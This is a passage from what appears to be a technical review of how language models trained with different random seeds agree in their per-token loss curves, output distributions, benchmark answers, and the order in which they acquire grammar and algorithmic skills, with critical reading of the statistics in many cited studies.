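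The researchers also argue that the match between seeds makes training dynamics a less likely cause of the power law. The match does suggest that random noise isn't the cause, but runs with different seeds still share an optimisation method and a schedule, so general features of training could affect them all in the same way. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) found that loss across eight model sizes followed one power law, with an exponent close to one-third, after a fitted constant was subtracted for each size.

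### Do tokens really learn in steps?

A sigmoid fit gives a learning time even for a token whose loss never drops suddenly. If the loss falls in a straight line throughout training, a very wide sigmoid fits it almost perfectly with its centre nearly anywhere, so the learning time means very little. Age of acquisition has a related weakness because it assigns a time even to tokens the model never learned.

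The fitted sigmoids together reproduce the average loss accurately, but flexible curves fitted separately to each token would do this whether the tokens improved suddenly or gradually. The match is therefore not strong evidence of steps. The reconstruction with a single shared pulse is more informative, because it shows that differences in the size and sharpness of the drops have little effect on the overall curve. However, the researchers took the learning times from the same losses they then reconstructed.

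Some of the similarity between pulses also comes from the method. Every fitted pulse has the same bump shape, stretched to a different width and height, and centring the pulses removes differences in timing. The researchers compared the average pulse for each of seven kinds of text with the overall average, using cosine similarity, which ignores height and equals 1 for identical shapes. All seven scored at least 0.999. But two of these bumps score 0.91 even when one is twice as sharp as the other, so a high score is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems.

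The plots of individual tokens can't settle the question either, because the researchers chose tokens with a strong signal. *Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* examined OLMo-2 models trained on different amounts of text and found that per-token curves were often noisy and had no obvious shared form. Power laws fitted a substantial fraction of them well. Those fits conflict with the view that models learn nearly every token in a step, although a sigmoid and a power law may both fit a noisy curve tolerably. A fairer test would fit each form to part of a token's curve and see which predicts the rest better. Researchers could do this with the million per-token curves that accompany *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*.

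The study also tested its method on artificial data, where the difficulty of each example is known. Small transformers learned to work out arithmetic expressions of ten lengths, using remainders after division by 23. The researchers measured the loss only on the answer, which was one of 23 tokens. For most answers, the loss started at nearly the same value, then dropped almost to zero within a limited stretch of training. The models learned shorter expressions before longer ones, as expected.

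When expressions of all lengths were equally common, the overall loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law. This supports the idea that the shape of the overall curve depends on how many easy and difficult things there are to learn. The reconstruction worked both here and when short expressions were much more common than long ones, so the method works when learning happens in steps. These results don't establish whether ordinary text is also learned in steps, because an arithmetic answer is either right or wrong, while a sentence can usually continue in several ways.

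The study's only numerical comparison of learning order between whole runs also used this artificial task. The researchers trained one model on each of the two mixtures of lengths and tested both on the same 10,000 expressions. Both models learned 5,955 of these within the observed period, and the orders in which they learned them had a rank correlation of 0.87. The order was less consistent among expressions that the models learned late.

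Length alone could produce a correlation this high. If two models learned ten equally large groups of expressions in order of length, but each learned the expressions within a group in its own random order, their rank correlation would be 0.99. The result therefore shows that both models moved from easy to difficult expressions, but not that they learned expressions of the same length in the same order. Comparing the observed correlation with the correlations obtained after shuffling learning times within each length would test for that.

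### Using learning times to change training

If learning times carry information about the text, they should help researchers choose what to train on next. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* tested this by training a 290-million-parameter reference model and estimating learning times for 1 billion tokens. The researchers scored each text sample by the share of its tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then continued training from step 2,000 with more high-scoring samples and fewer low-scoring ones. Loss on held-out text fell 11 per cent faster than with the original mixture.

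The high-scoring samples might have been more useful at any stage, so that comparison doesn't show that timing mattered. A further experiment with the arithmetic task tested timing more directly. The researchers resumed training from three points and added examples from one range of learning times at a time. The most useful examples were those the reference model had learned around the point where training resumed, and this range moved later as the starting point did. Examples learned much earlier or much later gave little benefit.

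Adding well-timed examples made the model learn many of the test expressions earlier, but did not consistently make the individual drops in loss steeper. Learning times therefore depend partly on the mixture of training data, so two models trained on different mixtures may learn the same tokens at different times, even if the broad order is the same.

The 11 per cent gain came from continuing to train the reference model from one of its own checkpoints, so it doesn't test whether learning times measured with one seed apply to another. In a later experiment, the researchers trained a 290-million-parameter model from scratch, using predictions of how much each sample's loss would fall at each stage. It reached a given loss about 1.12 times as fast as the baseline. Those predictions came from power laws fitted to losses averaged over the many tokens in each sample, so the experiment didn't directly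 test the learning times of individual tokens.

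## Outputs compared between runs that differ only in their seed

Two runs can have the same loss on every token and still make different predictions. To check whether runs with different seeds agree, researchers therefore have to compare the probabilities that the runs give to every possible next token.

### How to measure the difference

The standard measure is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If two models give probabilities p and q to each possible next token, the KL divergence between them is

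KL = Σ p × ln(p/q)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero if the models agree exactly, and it rises as their predictions move apart.

Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, "cat" and "dog". Model A gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and model B gives them 0.5 each. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats. Swapping the two models gives 0.51 nats, because the formula weights each word by the first model's probability.

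In a second sentence, B might give "cat" 0.9 and A might give it 0.5. If "cat" is correct in both sentences, the two models have the same average loss, 0.40 nats, but the KL divergence averages 0.44 nats. KL divergence can also detect a difference when the models have the same loss on a single token, as in the earlier example where both give "Lima" a probability of 0.25. If A gives "Cusco" 0.6 and "Bogotá" 0.15 while B does the reverse, the KL divergence is 0.62 nats.

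### Four phases of agreement

Most of the evidence comes from one collection of models, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). *PolyPythias* retrained the Pythia models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds per size. Together with the original runs, there are 50 runs with 154 checkpoints each. The seed sets the starting weights and shuffles the documents before the training program packs them into sequences, so models with different seeds train on the same text divided into different sequences.

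Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five of the ten seeds at every size. They calculated the KL divergence between pairs of runs on 4,662 tokens of held-out text, at checkpoints from the start of training to step 128,000. They preferred this to correlating the runs' losses, because that correlation can be low when the predictions are similar and high when they differ. Two untrained models make almost identical predictions, but the tiny random variations in their losses from token to token are uncorrelated. Two models that both predict by token frequency, one more confidently than the other, have almost perfectly correlated losses but assign different probabilities.

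Agreement between seeds went through four phases.

| Phase | Steps | Agreement between seeds | What the models are doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Almost constant | Giving every token nearly the same probability |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Rises quickly | Learning how common each token is |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Falls quickly | Starting to use context |
| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 onwards | Rises slowly, except in the smallest models | Using more distant context |

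Chang and colleagues saw a similar early peak, dip and recovery when they correlated losses across five runs of a different model.

The average loss fell throughout, even while the runs' predictions were diverging, which Fehlauer and colleagues find surprising. A simple example shows how this can happen. Two runs that predict only by token frequency agree closely. If one run then learns to use context in legal phrases and the other in recipes, both improve and their predictions diverge. Their predictions converge again once each run has learned what the other learned first. The results fit this account but do not establish it, because the runs would also diverge if they learned to use context in the same places but made different predictions from it.

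Some of the divergence also comes from the models' growing confidence, because models that make vague predictions cannot diverge much. If two models give "cat" probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the KL divergence is only 0.02 nats, but it rises to 1.76 nats if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

Larger models reconverged faster. In the smallest, agreement levelled off at around step 2,000, and the runs finished about as far apart as they had started. Those runs could still have learned some of the same things, because untrained models already agree closely by giving nearly equal probabilities to everything. The figures for the largest size include seed 3, a run that van der Wal and colleagues identified as faulty. It appears in four of the ten pairs, so normal runs of that size may agree more closely than the average.

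The cause of the reconvergence that begins at step 2,000 is uncertain. Around that step, the models also get better at using distant context, which the researchers measured by how much better a model predicts a token from the preceding 400 tokens than from 50. They suggest that induction heads may stabilise training. These attention heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. However, Pythia's warm-up ends at about step 1,430, so the learning rate peaks shortly before the runs begin to reconverge. Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that the warm-up may distort the early phases. They also note that the three smallest sizes had the same learning rates but different levels of agreement, so the learning rate cannot fully explain the results.

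The phases also appeared when the researchers restricted the comparison to pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In the MultiBERTs, which fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, they found the last two phases. They could not observe the first two because those models have no checkpoints between the start and step 20,000.

### Where the runs agree, and by how much

The runs agreed most on common tokens and on function words, such as "the", "of" and "she". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they finished further apart than they had started. Common tokens are often function words, so Fehlauer and colleagues also fitted a regression that included both properties, the part of speech of the preceding token and the model's size. Frequency still had an effect after controlling for the other variables.

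The divergence for individual tokens ranged from 0.01 for "ptions" to 2.87 for "LEY", with a median of about 0.41. If these figures are in nats, the divergence for a typical token is slightly higher than in the first cat-and-dog example. Many of the tokens with the lowest values are word endings, which the preceding letters almost determine.

In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) estimated the divergence differently, from the probabilities that models gave to 10,000 whole passages. They used seven seeds of the 410-million-parameter model and left out the two faulty ones. At the end of training, the runs were about 0.1 bits apart per byte of text, or about 0.3 nats per token at roughly four bytes per token. This is broadly in line with the other study.

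The difference between seeds gives us a noise floor for comparing model sizes. The predictions of finished Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters were 0.15 to 1.7 bits per byte apart, although the models had all read the same text in the same order. Predictions therefore differ more between models of different sizes than between two seeds of the 410-million-parameter model. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because larger models predict better. In a separate set of 50 models, reducing the finished weights to 8-bit precision, a common way to save memory, changed predictions by a median of 0.44 bits per byte.

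Kishino and colleagues also found that a model's predictions settle while its weights continue to drift. Late in training, the squared distance the weights had moved grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The corresponding change in outputs grew only as about the 0.2 power of the number of steps, so ten times as many steps would increase that change by a factor of about 1.6.

### Stable scores, different answers

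Van der Wal and colleagues tested their runs on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Runs of the same size had similar accuracy, apart from two faulty runs. Larger models did better, except on tasks that were too hard for every model.

They also checked whether runs gave the same answer to each question, using Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

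On two sets of science questions, κ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. The researchers suspect that κ peaked early because all the models began with the same wrong default answers.

Suppose each question has four equally common answers. Two runs would then agree 25 per cent of the time by chance, and a κ of 0.5 means that they give the same answer 62.5 per cent of the time. If both runs were right on half the questions but were otherwise unrelated, they would agree only a third of the time, for a κ of 0.11. Runs with a κ of 0.5 therefore agree much more than their accuracy alone would explain, but changing the seed would still change more than a third of the answers while leaving the score about the same.

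The researchers also trained small classifiers at each checkpoint to extract information such as parts of speech, names and topics from the models' internal activity. The classifiers' accuracy developed in much the same way in every run. Accuracy curves for different model sizes had an average correlation of 0.99, but this is weak evidence because most of the curves rise quickly and then level off. The small spread between seeds is more informative.

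Finally, they summarised each model's weights with 14 statistics and used these to divide training into five states. In 48 of the 50 runs, the models went through the states in the same order. The timing was very consistent in the 160-million-parameter models, where the second transition came at step 18,000, give or take 800. In the 410-million-parameter models, it came at step 35,000, give or take 24,000, even with the faulty runs excluded. These states describe the weights, so a shared order of states does not show that the models learned the same skills in the same order.

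The two exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model. Their training loss spiked and their accuracy dropped suddenly, but their weight statistics had diverged from those of the other runs long before the drop. Both look like failed runs rather than different ways of learning the same material, and researchers who average over seeds need to check for such failures.

### Starting weights and data order

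In most of these runs, the seed changes both the starting weights and the data order, so we cannot tell which one causes a difference. The collection also lists six runs of the 160-million-parameter model that vary only one of the two, three for data order and three for starting weights. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used such runs to study how the influence of different kinds of text changes during training. The broad pattern was similar whichever one varied, though data order seemed to cause somewhat more variation.

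Another study found that starting weights mattered more, but it measured something different. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained a "teacher" model to favour an animal, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a "student" model on the lists. They counted how often the student came to favour that animal more than every control student did. This happened in 47 per cent of trials when teacher and student shared their starting weights but not their data order, in 16 per cent when they shared their data order but not their starting weights, and in 19 per cent when they shared neither. Starting weights may therefore have a lasting effect that does not appear in ordinary predictions.

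To get pairs with the same data order but different starting weights, Tang and colleagues added two models to the runs they took from the collection. The three weight-only runs should already supply such pairs, so it makes sense to check that their starting weights really differ before using them.

*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) separated the two factors more thoroughly, but only in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a particular task. It paired every set of starting weights for the model's final layer with every data order. The two factors contributed about equally to the spread in scores, and varying either one alone produced almost as much spread as varying both.

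### Runs that disagree on unusual sentences

Models that score similarly on ordinary examples can differ greatly on others. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) showed this by fine-tuning 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small added classifier and the order of the training examples.

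On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and two copies gave the same answer to 93.1 per cent of questions on average. A second test used sentences designed to defeat shortcuts. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the words match will predict that it does. On examples like this, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent across the copies. The copies were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories of trick sentences, so most of the variation was in one category.

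Later work suggests that training led these copies to distinct solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that other researchers found the copies that handled such sentences relatively well in different basins of the loss from those that relied on matching words. Basins are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

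In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) looked for such clusters by training many more seeds than usual. In one experiment, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions. The training questions were consistent with two rules, moving the main auxiliary verb to the front or moving the first one. The rules differ on sentences such as "The dog that can swim will bark", where moving the main auxiliary correctly puts "will" at the front and moving the first one puts "can" there.

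The researchers trained each configuration with 80 seeds. In one comparison, three-layer models scored around 70 per cent on sentences that separate the rules, so they did not apply either rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent but some scored 0, so each applied one rule consistently, but not always the same one. This complicates the finding that larger models make more similar predictions, because some pairs of the larger models disagreed completely even though each model was more consistent.

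A second experiment used Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models. Zhao and colleagues replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. When questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the scores of the 80 copies of the half-billion-parameter model formed two clusters. One cluster was near zero because its models did not answer in the required format, and the other was at or above 25 per cent, the level of random guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter copies consistently scored about 25 per cent or higher. The clusters also appeared in the loss on the questions, so the scoring method did not create them, but the overall training loss formed a single cluster.

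These experiments are limited as evidence about ordinary training, because the first used artificial sentences and the second started from models that already shared most of their weights. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports related behaviour in the PolyPythias runs, which learned from ordinary text. One task was to repeat a string of characters. Some of the small models never learned it, and those that did learned it at quite different training steps. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes eventually solved the main example, but when the researchers tried several strings on the largest size, only seven of the ten runs solved every one.

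Baherwani and colleagues attribute the variation to the starting weights, but the data order also differed between those runs. Their main results also use only one prompt per task, which makes the results sensitive to small differences between models.

### How agreement and disagreement fit together

Training minimises a model's average loss, which rare cases hardly affect. If a construction affects one token in 100,000 and two runs differ by 3 nats on it, their average losses differ by only 0.00003 nats, far too little to notice. A sample of 4,662 tokens, the size that Fehlauer and colleagues used, would have less than a 5 per cent chance of including such a token. Two runs can therefore have nearly identical losses and a low average KL divergence, yet behave in opposite ways when tested on that construction.

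Runs disagree on strange text, but also on rare words in ordinary documents and on many routine science questions. They agree most where the training text largely determines the prediction, as with common function words, and less where the model has seen few examples or where several rules fit those examples equally well.

Both question-forming rules fit every question in the training data, so runs that adopt different rules can reasonably be said to have learned the same things if the aim is to compare how well they predict text like their training data. But these runs handle unusual sentences differently, so a researcher who wants to know how another run will behave in a new situation needs to know which rule it adopted.

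The choice of measure can also hide such differences. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds across 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and model configuration. It converted accuracy to a learning score from 0 to 1, then measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores among the seeds. The median gap was 0.02 and the mean was 0.06, so most results were stable and a minority varied much more. But the conversion deliberately compresses differences below 50 per cent accuracy. A seed with chance accuracy and one with zero accuracy would differ by only 0.07, although the second may have learned an incorrect rule.

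Studies that use only a few seeds can also miss a minority solution. If one run in five adopts it, a study with three seeds has about a 51 per cent chance of missing it, and a study with ten seeds has about an 11 per cent chance. Averages are also misleading here. If four runs in five score 100 per cent and the fifth scores 0, the mean is 80 per cent, a score that no run achieved.

### Evidence from larger models

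Repeating a large training run is expensive, so most comparisons between seeds use models with fewer than a billion parameters. The trend in PolyPythias suggests that larger models' outputs on ordinary text would differ less between seeds, but that trend is based on only five small model sizes.

Smith, Reddy and Schwab report a similar result for a somewhat larger model in *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, an abstract for the American Physical Society's March 2026 meeting. Their variants of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which differed in starting weights, data order or the subset of data used, had different output distributions but became more similar during training. The abstract gives no figures, so we cannot compare the size of the effect with that in smaller models.

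At a larger scale, *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) trained ten models with the design of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, each on 210 billion tokens. The runs differed only in their starting weights. Repeated runs at that size are rare, but the study used these to compare benchmark scores, which can match even when individual answers differ. Van der Wal and colleagues reported in 2025 that the checkpoints were not public, so other researchers could not measure the KL divergence between the runs.

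## The order in which grammar and skills appear

Losses and output distributions show how well models predict text, but not which abilities they have. To compare the order in which models acquire abilities, researchers test successive checkpoints on specific skills, such as making a verb agree with its subject or translating a word. The results depend heavily on how researchers decide that a model has learned a skill, and on how they treat skills it never learns.

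### Scores on 67 grammar tests

In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) studied how language models learn English grammar. They used BLiMP, a collection of 67 tests, each with 1,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences. One sentence in each pair contains an error, as in "Galileo had talked to Bell" and "This car had talked to Bell". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

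The researchers trained four copies of a four-layer GPT-2 model from different seeds on Wikipedia and a collection of books. They also trained three copies on other text (web pages, film and television subtitles, and news) and one larger, 12-layer model. At each checkpoint, they measured each model's accuracy on the 67 tests and correlated its scores with another model's scores from the same step.

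The models trained from four different seeds correlated very highly with one another by step 10,000, when they still predicted text poorly, and they remained highly correlated afterward. Models trained on different text agreed less, but their agreement grew during training. The four-layer and 12-layer models learned at different speeds, so the researchers compared them at equal perplexity and found correlations above 0.9.

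Choshen and colleagues conclude that models learn grammar in a consistent order. However, a high correlation between two models at one step shows only that they do well on the same tests and badly on the same tests at that step. Much of the correlation can come from tests whose scores hardly change during training. A model that used only word frequencies got seven of the 67 tests entirely right and eight entirely wrong, so part of the spread in scores comes from how the tests are constructed.

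Suppose two models score 100 per cent on four of ten tests and 0 on another four throughout training. At some checkpoint, model A scores 90 per cent on the ninth test and 50 on the tenth, while model B scores 50 and 90. The models are learning these last two tests in opposite orders, and no other scores change, but their scores across all ten tests correlate at 0.93.

Another result is better evidence of a shared order. Choshen and colleagues took several fixed checkpoints of the larger model and correlated each one with every checkpoint of the smaller model. The correlation peaked near the point where the two had the same average accuracy, then fell as the smaller model improved further. Tests with constant scores could keep a correlation high but couldn't make it rise and fall. So the two models seem to have gone through similar patterns of strengths and weaknesses in the same order.

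By contrast, the correlation between 5-gram models and the neural models was not high, and it did not peak when their average accuracy matched. Equal average scores on BLiMP are therefore not enough to make two models correlate highly.

The two sizes also agreed on individual sentence pairs, with an average kappa of 0.83. On the science questions that van der Wal and colleagues used, the kappa between different seeds of one model was only about 0.5 by the end of training.

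Some scores fell during training. The models started with high scores on one test that can be solved by always preferring "she" or "he" to "herself" or "himself", but those scores later declined. If a test counts as learned when its score first passes a threshold, this one would count as learned very early, although the models had only learned to prefer common words.

Small differences between scores are also unreliable. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the overall BLiMP scores of three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model differed by up to 1.6 points. Scores on individual tests probably vary more, because averaging over 67 tests removes some of the noise. Two tests with nearly equal scores may therefore switch order by chance.

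### Ninety-one tasks in ten models

A more direct approach is to find when each model learns each skill and compare the orders. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, did this to test what they call the implicit curriculum hypothesis, that skills emerge in a stable order across models, with simple skills before the skills built from them. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2021), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, had already used "implicit curricula" for the order in which networks learn examples when researchers don't impose one on the training data, and found that order highly consistent.

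Liu and colleagues wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks. The simple tasks include copying a string, turning "run" into "running", naming a country's capital and answering arithmetic questions. The composite tasks chain simple operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING" or the Spanish "hola" into "olleh", which is "hello" backwards.

The paper tests models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters from four families: OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia. It uses about 20 checkpoints per model, from up to the first trillion tokens of training. The text describes nine models, but the main table of correlations has ten because it includes a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters.

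The researchers counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80 per cent. They calculated the rank correlation between each pair of models, which compares the order in which the two models learned the tasks and ignores the exact learning times. Across the 45 pairs, the correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying and simple questions about whom a pronoun refers to came early in every model. Changing between upper and lower case came next, followed by word forms such as plurals, then translation, then the harder tasks.

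The families trained on different text, so a shared sequence of batches can't explain the agreement between them. Size seems to have mattered at least as much as family. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model correlated at 0.92 with the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, but at only 0.72 with the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model.

The study by Liu and colleagues has only one run per model, so it can't show how much of the disagreement is noise. *Logic Before Language* (2026) cites it and 2023 work by Evanson and colleagues for the claim that skills develop consistently across seeds, families and training mixtures. The data from Liu and colleagues support the claim only for families and mixtures.

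The learning times are also coarse. With 91 tasks and about 20 checkpoints, many tasks must share a learning time, and we cannot tell which of those tasks was learned first.

Luck can also matter, because three of the six logic tasks have only 12 true-or-false questions each. A model that guesses has about a 2 per cent chance of getting at least ten right, enough to pass the 80 per cent threshold. Over 20 independent attempts, it has about a one-in-three chance of passing at least once. But lucky guesses do not explain the main result, because a stricter rule that required three consecutive checkpoints above 80 per cent gave an average correlation of 0.79 across nine models.

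### Composite tasks and their parts

The hypothesis also predicts that a composite task appears no earlier than the tasks it combines. This held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases, the composite came before one of its parts, and in three it came before both. All three involved picking out a first letter. The simple version of that task can use a whole sentence, while the composites use single words, so the simple version may have been harder than it looked.

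The paper lists 38 composite tasks and does not explain where the 76 cases come from. Liu and colleagues also set the learning time of every task a model never learned to just after the last checkpoint. An unlearned composite therefore can't come before its parts, so some of the successes were automatic.

Twelve of the composites require writing a word backwards, and the researchers report that accuracy on reversal composites usually stayed at zero. If these 12 make up the same share of the 76 cases as of the 38 tasks, they account for 24 of the 54 successes, which leaves 30 successes in 52 cases. If each composite and its two parts came in random order, the composite would come last in about 17 of the 52 cases and first in about as many. It came first only three times, so the evidence still supports the prediction, though less strongly than the full count of 54 successes in 76 cases.

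Liu and colleagues also used a model's internal activity to predict its learning curves. For each task, they averaged the activity at the point where the model begins its answer, over the questions it answered correctly. They then predicted a composite task's accuracy curve from the curves of tasks with similar activity. The predicted and actual curves had an average squared correlation of 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model.

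As with loss curves, any two accuracy curves that rise during training will correlate. The average error is more informative, and it ranged from about 7 to 20 percentage points. It grew by 13.5 points on average when the researchers predicted from simple tasks alone. They also made each prediction within a single model, so the result doesn't show whether different models agree.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

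The main result uses an absolute threshold, which is the same accuracy for every task and model. A relative threshold is a fraction of the best accuracy a given model reaches on a given task. Suppose a model scores 0, 10, 30, 40 and 40 per cent on a task at five checkpoints. It never learns the task by an absolute threshold of 80 per cent. A relative threshold of 80 per cent requires only 32 per cent accuracy, so by that measure the model learns the task at the fourth checkpoint.

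In an appendix, Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of threshold using nine models, which form 36 pairs.

| Rule for when a task counts as learned | Average rank correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy at three consecutive checkpoints | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 50% of the model's own best | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

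The agreement is much weaker with relative thresholds. The correlation between the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model falls from 0.72 with the 50 per cent absolute threshold to 0.09 with the 50 per cent relative threshold. The Pythia models, which trained on the same text in the same order, still correlate with each other at 0.75 to 0.87 when the relative threshold is used.

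Liu and colleagues suggest that relative thresholds are misleading because they depend on each model's best score. They argue that a weak model may reach its threshold early without being able to do the task, while a stronger model may never reach its own. The first claim is plausible. A model whose best score is 5 per cent "learns" the task at 4 per cent, and the timing is mostly noise, which lowers the correlation. The second claim conflicts with their definition, because any model whose best score is above zero must reach 80 per cent of that score at some checkpoint.

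The gap may also arise because the order under an absolute threshold depends on both when accuracy rises and how high it finally gets. Suppose accuracy on two tasks rises steadily throughout training, to 100 per cent on one and 85 per cent on the other. The first task reaches 80 per cent accuracy after 80 per cent of training, and the second after 94 per cent. Under a relative threshold, both tasks count as learned at the same time. Two models that are alike only in which tasks are difficult for them will therefore tend to have similar orders under an absolute threshold.

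An absolute threshold makes sense for predicting when a new model will be usable for a task. For finding out whether two models improve at different skills in the same order, the relative results also matter, and they show only moderate agreement. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) found that the choice of measure also changes learning times within a single model. The log-probability of the correct answer reached the midpoint between its starting and final values 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50 per cent.

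### Tasks that neither model learns

Absolute thresholds also have a problem, because models never reach them on some tasks. Suppose two models are tested on ten tasks. Both fail to learn the same five, and they learn the other five in exactly opposite orders.

| Task | Position in model A | Position in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 to 10 (never learned) | 8 each | 8 each |

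The five unlearned tasks tie for places 6 to 10, so each gets the average rank, 8. The two models learned the other five tasks in opposite orders, but the rank correlation is still 0.72 because the same five tasks come last for both.

Liu and colleagues ranked unlearned tasks in this way but do not report how many each model had. Their remark about reversal suggests that there were often around 12, and a small model may have failed many more. We can calculate the effect for 91 tasks, ignoring other ties. If the same 12 tasks went unlearned in both models and the other 79 were learned in unrelated orders, the rank correlation would still be 0.34. To reach 0.81, the orders of those 79 tasks would have to correlate at about 0.71. If the same 40 tasks went unlearned in both models, the correlation would be 0.81 even if the other 51 were learned in unrelated orders.

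These examples show a weakness in the measure but do not refute the finding. Some evidence also suggests that ties are not the main explanation. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 50 per cent can only reduce the number of unlearned tasks, yet it raised the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.86 for the nine models in the appendix. This is not conclusive, because a lower threshold also lets more tasks pass at the first checkpoints, which creates ties among the tasks learned earliest. On true-or-false questions, a model can pass the 50 per cent threshold by guessing.

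Shared failures could also explain part of the link with size, since models of similar size probably fail many of the same tasks. Liu and colleagues could test this by recalculating each correlation using only the tasks both models learned and reporting how many tasks remained.

### Order when every task is equally common

Ordinary training text gives models far more practice at some skills than others, which could by itself produce a common order. Billa removed this difference by training small transformers only on eight algorithmic tasks, in equal proportions. The tasks were copying digits, reversing them, comparing two numbers, finding the parity of a string of bits, sorting, addition, finding remainders and multiplication. Each had three levels of difficulty, also in equal proportions. The models came in six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters.

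A task counted as learned when accuracy reached 50 per cent and stayed at or above that level for three consecutive checkpoints. The table gives the training step at which each of five tasks was learned at the hardest level.

| Task | 0.4M | 1.8M | 7.4M | 25M | 85M | 151M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing | 700 | 700 | 400 | 700 | 500 | 500 |
| Sorting | 1,500 | 1,800 | 1,700 | 1,500 | 1,700 | 1,600 |
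| Addition | 7,500 | 10,500 | 6,900 | 11,500 | 7,900 | 13,000 |
| Remainders | 16,000 | 9,100 | 8,100 | 6,200 | 6,000 | 5,800 |
| Multiplication | Never | 54,000 | 56,000 | 43,500 | 43,000 | Run ended early |

The broad order is the same at every size, and task frequency can't explain it. But addition came before remainders in two models and after them in the other four. The order of these two tasks can also change between runs of the same size. Billa reports another run of the smallest model in which remainders came at step 16,000 and addition at step 19,500, the reverse of the order in the table.

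Billa trained every size with three seeds. The step at which models learned each hard task (addition, remainders and multiplication) typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds, but models still learned the easy tasks before the hard ones. This order is not fully independent evidence, because Billa sorted the tasks into easy and hard partly by when the models had learned them. The additional seeds could have contradicted the grouping and did not, but the paper gives only a summary of the order across seeds.

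The grouping also has exceptions at the lowest difficulty level. The 7.4-million-parameter model learned parity, an "easy" task, at step 2,800, after it had learned all three "hard" tasks at that level.

At the middle level, models of every size learned all five easy tasks before any of the three hard ones. The learning times of the smallest and largest models have a rank correlation of 0.95 at this level, but the split between easy and hard tasks would produce a correlation of about 0.71 on average even if the order within each group were random. With only eight tasks, the remaining agreement depends on where a few of them fall in the order.

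Billa also tested whether Pythia models could work out the order of several objects from clues. The 2.8-billion-parameter model scored 0 per cent up to step 10,000 and reached 50 per cent only at the end of training. The 410-million-parameter model peaked at 28 per cent and then fell to 4 per cent. There is no clear point at which the smaller model learned this skill, so studies that compare sizes have to decide how to treat tasks that some models don't learn.

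### A small model's path replayed on a large one

If small and large models need help with the same skills at the same stages, developers could use a small model to plan the training of a large one. Choi, Sung and colleagues tried this with pretrained Pythia models in *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control* (2026). They trained a model further on five skills until its loss on each had fallen by a set factor. For example, with a factor of 2.8, a skill with a starting loss of 2.8 nats reaches its target when its loss falls to 1 nat.

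After each round of training, a program checked which skills were furthest from their targets and gave them a larger share of the next round's data. The path is the resulting sequence of data mixtures. The researchers recorded paths from the 70-million-parameter model and used them to train the 12-billion-parameter model on five types of question about short artificial stories.

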